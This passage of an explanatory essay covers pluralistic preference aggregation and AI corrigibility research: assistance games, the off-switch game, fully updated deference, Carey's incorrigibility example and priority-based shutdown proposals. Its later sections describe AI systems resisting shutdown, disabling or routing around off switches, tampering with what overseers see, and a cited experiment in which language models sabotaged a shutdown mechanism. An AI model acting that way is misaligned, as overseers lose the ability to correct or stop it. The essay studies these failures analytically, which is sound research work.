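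This gain comes from learning how people use the scale, not from learning that they value different things. Rescaling the shared scores almost never changes which of two answers scores higher, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent both before and after. Raj estimates the group's distribution and then treats it as known, a shortcut called *empirical Bayes* that ignores uncertainty about that distribution.

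Raters' demographics were a poor substitute for data from the raters themselves. Raj tested six demographic variables, including age, education and politics. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in how generously people marked. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted multilevel models to several sets of safety ratings. Demographics improved the fit for most sets, but reduced the variation between raters by only 5.25 per cent on average.

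### When majorities go in circles

Even if we know what each person wants, we still have to decide how to combine their preferences. Majorities can prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, even if no individual has circular preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of nearly equal size. Suppose 30 per cent of people always choose B over A, 35 per cent always choose A over C, and 35 per cent always choose C over B. Each group chooses at random for the other two pairs.

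A has the highest average win rate, at 51 per cent, so RLHF without a KL penalty would train a policy that always gives A. Yet B beats A in 65 per cent of comparisons. A tiny change in the sizes of the groups could make the policy switch entirely from A to B.

Munos and colleagues instead predict the winner of each pair directly, the approach described earlier for cycles, and look for a Nash equilibrium, the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

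maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

A rival can always copy π and win half the time, so the highest win rate π can guarantee is 50 per cent. No alternative beats a policy that achieves this. In the example, this Nash policy gives A 35 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 30 per cent. Small changes in the groups change these percentages only slightly.

Munos and colleagues trained a policy to summarise text by training it against a mixture of itself and the starting model. An AI judge preferred the best version to an RLHF policy in 60 per cent of comparisons. They say this does not establish which method is better, because the two used different learned preference models.

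Nash learning still does not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the opening example, A beats B 60–40 and there is no cycle, so the Nash policy always gives A and the minority never gets B.

### How much average value can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on this loss. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. People choose by the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap in value multiplied by α, the measure of reliability in the Boltzmann rule. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

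D = (α/2) × (1 + e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−α))

If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one in 1 per cent of comparisons, α is about 4.6 and D is about 2.3. Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 90 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.0475. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.1 and the others about 0.043, but no one can tell from the comparisons which answer is special.

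Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, D, with or without a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model. RLHF's guarantee is worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion can exceed D but not D², which is about 5.5 here. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with α.

The exponential result depends on an unusual set of comparisons, nearly all of which involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards of the other answers then depend mainly on how they do against this one, and only a little on which of them people would prefer. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model's own answers. Their limits also describe the worst population, not a typical one, and a high average can still leave some people badly served.

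### One standard, many, or a discussion?

The case for one shared standard is strongest when an answer affects people other than the user. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison should not get them just because that person would rate the answer highly. A single standard is also easier for outsiders to inspect. The main objection is that it treats one group's judgement as everyone's. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) points out that the usual approach assumes that a broadly acceptable standard exists and that a small, central group can determine it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that aligning models with average preferences erases legitimate differences, even when developers call the process democratic.

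Personalisation avoids averaging people's preferences when each person can have what they want. For example, a model could tell a low-income student about the Pell Grant without telling everyone else. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compact design that learns a few shared reward functions and represents each person by the weight they give to each function. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) infer a probability distribution for each user's preferences before deriving the weights, because users often supply little data. They report more accurate predictions than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

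Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested how quickly a system can adapt to each student. A language model played the students, who each asked a tutor 24 questions and chose between answers in two of six teaching styles. The system learned a prior from earlier students and updated it after each choice. Compared with showing two styles at random, this reduced the avoidable loss by 44 to 48 per cent. The result may not carry over to real students, although the language model's choices matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the researchers' choices matched each other.

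A system with no earlier users needs another source for its prior. Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model guess a person's preferences about matters such as transport and cars. Across seven survey datasets, these guesses made the first predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed prior did. The model's stated uncertainty was much less useful, and the researchers had to widen the plausible ranges it gave by a factor of about 16.

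The main objection to personalisation is that what a user picks may be bad for the user or for others. A system that adapts to someone who enjoys flattery will flatter them, and inferring their preferences more accurately makes this worse. Personalisation therefore suits teaching styles better than medical facts or requests that could harm a third party. Using group membership to fill gaps in a person's data adds a risk of stereotyping, and the small effect of demographics on ratings suggests that these guesses would often be inaccurate too.

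Deliberation lets people give reasons and change their minds before anyone combines their views. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a process in which a language model helps to interview people about what they value in particular situations. The process then reconciles their values into a target that the participants endorse. Deliberation could correct the Pell Grant case, because wealthier students who heard why the information matters might gladly accept an extra paragraph. The main objection is that discussion may not end in agreement. If the participants still divide 60–40 after hearing each other's reasons, someone has to choose between counting everyone's view equally and giving more weight to stronger feelings.

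## Would an AI that is unsure of human values accept correction?

However developers combine people's preferences, the result may be wrong, and someone may need to correct the system or switch it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a box of old papers when its owner reaches for the off switch. If the robot's reward function assigns 10 points to clearing the box, the robot would lose those points by being shut down, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. But if the robot aims to do what the owner values and is unsure what that is, the owner's reach for the switch is evidence that the papers matter.

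### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the second kind of robot as one player in a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that stands for what the person values. The person knows θ, while the AI starts with a prior over it and updates it by watching what the person does. The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

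An assistance game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. A robot that infers its owner's reward function and adopts it as its own might try to get coffee for itself in the morning. In an assistance game, the robot gets its reward when the owner has coffee. The owner also has a reason to teach the robot, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were there.

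An example about office supplies shows why it can help for a person to teach a robot what they value. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. If the robot expects the person to choose this way, it learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each to signal that the two are about equally valuable, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, and this gain of 3.2 is much larger than the 0.04 lost on the person's own two items.

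Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them as separate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current situation and its posterior over θ, without the full history. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most cooperative games with hidden information, though they are still hard.

### The off-switch game

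*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem of shutdown to one decision. The AI can act immediately, which is worth U to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The person knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

A rational person lets the AI go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, waiting is at least as good as acting, which has expected value E[U], or shutting down, which has value 0. Waiting is strictly better than both if the AI assigns nonzero probability to U being positive and to U being negative.

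Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the box contains junk and a 30 per cent chance that it contains letters. Clearing the box is worth 10 if it holds junk and −15 if it holds letters. Clearing it at once therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Waiting for the owner's decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the owner will save the letters. The 4.5-point difference is the value of the information in the owner's decision.

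Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e

This is more than 2.5 only if e is below 4.5/11.5, or about 39 per cent. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes surer that the box contains junk.

| Probability of junk | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect owner | Value of waiting, owner errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
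|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.50 | 7.00 | 5.85 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.50 | 9.00 | 7.95 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.90 | 8.90 | 1.5% |

An AI that is 99 per cent sure its action is right should wait for its owner's approval only if the owner is nearly infallible. Acting without approval can be the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car already has the correct destination, and the toddler would probably press a stop button for bad reasons, so the car should not offer one.

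A constant error rate is a little unfair to people, who are usually more careful when more is at stake. The paper therefore also considers a person whose mistakes become rarer as the absolute value of U grows, and an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then:

σ²s − |μ|c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving the action rises with U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, s would be zero and the switch would only be a drawback. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive if the person's decisions carry information about U.

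Developers can't avoid this problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In numerical examples, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI did the most good when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra doubt made it defer more and help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The off-switch result also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. If the penalty were 0.2 points, a robot that was 99 per cent sure would act without waiting, even with a perfect owner, because waiting would gain it only 0.15 points. A second assumption, which the paper names as an important limitation, is that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. An AI with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

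### When the AI has learned all it can

This possibility leads to what critics call the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the argument, and Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of assistance games.

In the example of the box, the robot could disable its switch and look inside. If it can recognise valuable letters perfectly, doing so is worth 7, the same as waiting for a perfect owner and more than the 5.85 from waiting for one who errs 10 per cent of the time. Even before it looks, the robot has a reason to prevent a shutdown if it expects to be able to look later.

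The result is worse if none of the AI's hypotheses is close to what people want. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has three hypotheses: people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off, which rules out the first hypothesis. If filling the universe with the right item scores 100, guessing between the other two has an expected score of 50. Letting people take over might score 60, since whatever they want presumably involves some of the right item, so deferring is better than guessing. But the AI could score 100 by refusing to shut down, finding out which of the two items people prefer, and filling the universe with it. People want neither, but the AI can't learn this from their answer because it considers only those two possibilities.

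The AI may also stop deferring before it is certain. Yudkowsky points out that it stops exploring once it expects no more useful evidence. From then on, it acts as if the average of its remaining hypotheses were the true reward function, as in the earlier result about posterior means. If the robot still thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of junk but would learn nothing new from the owner's decision, waiting is worth only 2.5 times the chance of approval.

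Russell replies that an AI could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its prior gave the true one zero probability. With a good prior, an AI that had learned everything would resist shutdown only when shutdown was a mistake by the person's own standards, so deference would no longer be needed. He adds that small errors may be tolerable, since an AI that gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value would probably still do far better than people could on their own. Continuing to observe is also an action that could do harm, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line. An AI that is unsure whether people would object to it continuing to observe should let them decide.

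Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to write a learning rule that would end up close to human values after seeing all the evidence. He argues that an AI with such a rule would need no correction, but would still not accept any. Russell also compares a rule for learning values to an algorithm for finding a square root, which is an improvement on guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human values, but he does not agree that it makes the AI easier to shut down.

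According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. The flattered-raters case gives some reason to think it could, since a misspecified posterior put more probability on the wrong hypothesis as comparisons accumulated. An AI with the same faulty choice model would use it to interpret a person's attempt to switch it off. The reply about 99.9 per cent is sound only if the error has small consequences, and Skalse and Abate objected that a numerically small error can have large ones.

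Uncertainty about values gives an AI a reason to accept correction about things its designers expected it to learn, such as whether old papers are junk. It gives no reason to accept correction of mistakes in the prior or the choice model, which are the mistakes for which people would most need the off switch. Someone who trusted the prior completely could start a weak system with it, let that system learn, and inspect what it had learned before giving it any power, which would be safer than relying on a powerful system to defer while it learned.

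### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how small such a mistake can be. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person's θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the AI calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54. The AI is still uncertain about θ, but the risky action now looks better than the safe one either way, so the AI takes it whatever the person advises.

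In 5 per cent of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5 points. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path does not help, because the faulty AI calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for stopping.

Forcing the AI to obey the button helps at first. The person recommends the safe action and presses the button if the AI takes the risky path anyway. This earns 1 point when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it takes that route, and the average becomes negative again.

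Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed AI seek shutdown instead of doing anything useful. A reward equal to what the AI would have earned by continuing makes it indifferent to shutdown, so any trivial advantage can decide what it does. It won't avoid the button if doing so would earn it slightly less, but it will if it can gain slightly by using the button's hardware for something else.

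The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption, so the example is not evidence of how often such errors happen, but it does show that the off-switch theorem depends on a correct posterior. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, including the prior. It would be better for shutdown to depend on something much smaller, such as one verified piece of code.

### When the AI knows something the person does not

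An AI with a correct prior may still not defer to a rational person if each has private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an AI that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

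| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the user still approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so a perfectly helpful AI sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user.

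The problem arises because the AI cannot tell the user which code it has. If it could, the user would make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and the AI could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss, so an AI can always defer to a person with that knowledge.

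Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the best policy less deferential. Letting the two communicate in a limited way can do the same, even though it never lowers the best average outcome they can achieve. So developers cannot assume that seeing more of what an AI is doing will strengthen its incentive to wait.

In this example the AI skips approval for the user's benefit, but an AI with bad values might skip it too, and a developer who sees only the skipped approval cannot tell the difference. Private information also weakens another advantage of assistance games. Because the reward depends on what really happens, not on ratings, an AI has no reason to hide a failed installation just to get a better rating. But Garber and colleagues cite related work in which an assistance game gives the AI a reason to tamper with what the person sees.

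### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players gain a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each incorrect change.

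The usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, did badly. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly puts blocks in the wrong place, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depends on what the person does, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant's actions helped.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward. The search uses these predictions to choose actions that are useful across the plans that still seem likely. For example, the assistant can safely dig a foundation early because this takes little knowledge of the plan, but it has to know more before adding decorations.

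The table shows results over 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training data. A program trained to imitate people played the part of the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best of four versions | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

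Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. The players rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant that was pretrained and then fine-tuned on examples, and nearly as helpful as an expert human player.

The assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The theory of assistance games predicts this behaviour, and the task was far larger than earlier ones. But the correction concerned wall height, which the assistant's prior already treated as uncertain. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the prior was close to correct, and the assistant had no off switch to disable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that assistance games can produce useful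 assistants, but it provides very little evidence about the disputed cases, where the prior is wrong.

The researchers hope to apply the method to language models in place of RLHF. That would require a good model of how people respond to an assistant in open-ended conversation, which is much harder to build than a model of how they place blocks.

### Ranking obedience above usefulness

Two proposals from 2025 try to make an AI accept shutdown even when it is sure it knows better. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five, in order of priority:

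1. waiting for approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that the lower objectives cannot outweigh the first. If the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted sum by 20 points. The AI could gain at most 12 points from truthfulness, 5 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task, if the task is worth between −1 and 1. These add up to 19, so it waits. The calculation doesn't depend on what the AI believes about human values, so a robot that was 99 per cent sure the box contained junk would still ask.

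Under this proposal, the AI waits for approval however poor the person's judgement is, so its good behaviour depends on that person refusing whenever refusing is better. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, since an obedient AI can do harm under a careless overseer. Asking before every action would also be slow, and a person who approved hundreds of actions a day might stop reading them.

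The guarantee for a single decision tolerates small errors in the five scores, but the guarantee for a sequence of decisions covers only an AI that values a reward at the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. This is because each safety margin (the amount by which a higher objective outweighs the lower ones) must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9. The guarantee that people will benefit over many steps is even weaker, because it requires the task score never to fall below its maximum and allows no error.

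Nayebi suggests ways to compute the five scores for current language models, including tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness and an ordinary RLHF score for the task. Getting these scores right is then the main remaining problem, and a serious one, because a policy can over-optimise a learned truthfulness score just as it can any other learned score.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that uncertainty about values is necessary but not enough. They simulated 1,000 people who each made 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that used only the most probable reward function never deferred to them, as the theory predicts for a person who makes mistakes. Even a rough approximation of the posterior was better than ignoring uncertainty.

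Benavoli and colleagues first add a way for people to say that two options are incomparable, a case of *incomplete preferences*. Suppose a patient compares a frank answer that scores 3 for honesty and 1 for comfort with a gentle answer that scores 1 and 3. If the patient has to pick, the choice depends on how much weight honesty gets at that moment. At 60 per cent the frank answer wins by 2.2 to 1.8, and at 40 per cent it loses by the same amount. These changing choices look like mistakes to an AI that assumes a single scale, and an AI that is sure of its own estimate has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

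With this change, they prove that deferring to an otherwise rational person is never dominated, meaning that neither of the AI's other options is clearly better. This is weaker than the original off-switch result, because acting without permission may not be clearly worse either. The AI needs a rule for cases where neither is clearly better, and they assume it does nothing until the person decides. If the person also makes real mistakes, an AI without uncertainty still has no reason to defer.

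Their second addition gives shutdown commands strict priority. A fixed bonus for obeying can be outweighed. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 3, an AI with 34 tasks left gains more by continuing. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but it would also hide the differences between tasks, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 2. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the AI compare options first by whether they obey the command, and by task value only if they tie. No number of completed tasks can then make up for disobeying, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in the paper's title.

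The rule also has to make the AI shut down when told to and stay on otherwise. Learning this from comparisons would be unreliable. If the data did not record which command the person had given, the AI would learn whichever outcome people preferred more often. The paper recommends building in the priority and learning only the value of tasks.

The need for some such rule is practical as well as theoretical. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over users' messages. Evidently, stating a priority in the instructions does not ensure that the model adopts it.

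Strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries a small risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the command is clear, provided that something safe takes over, as a pilot does when the autopilot switches off. They leave open how to build such priorities into a real system. They also do not model time, although they note that an AI may accept a loss now to control the button later. An AI that controlled the button could obey every shutdown command it received while ensuring that it received few.
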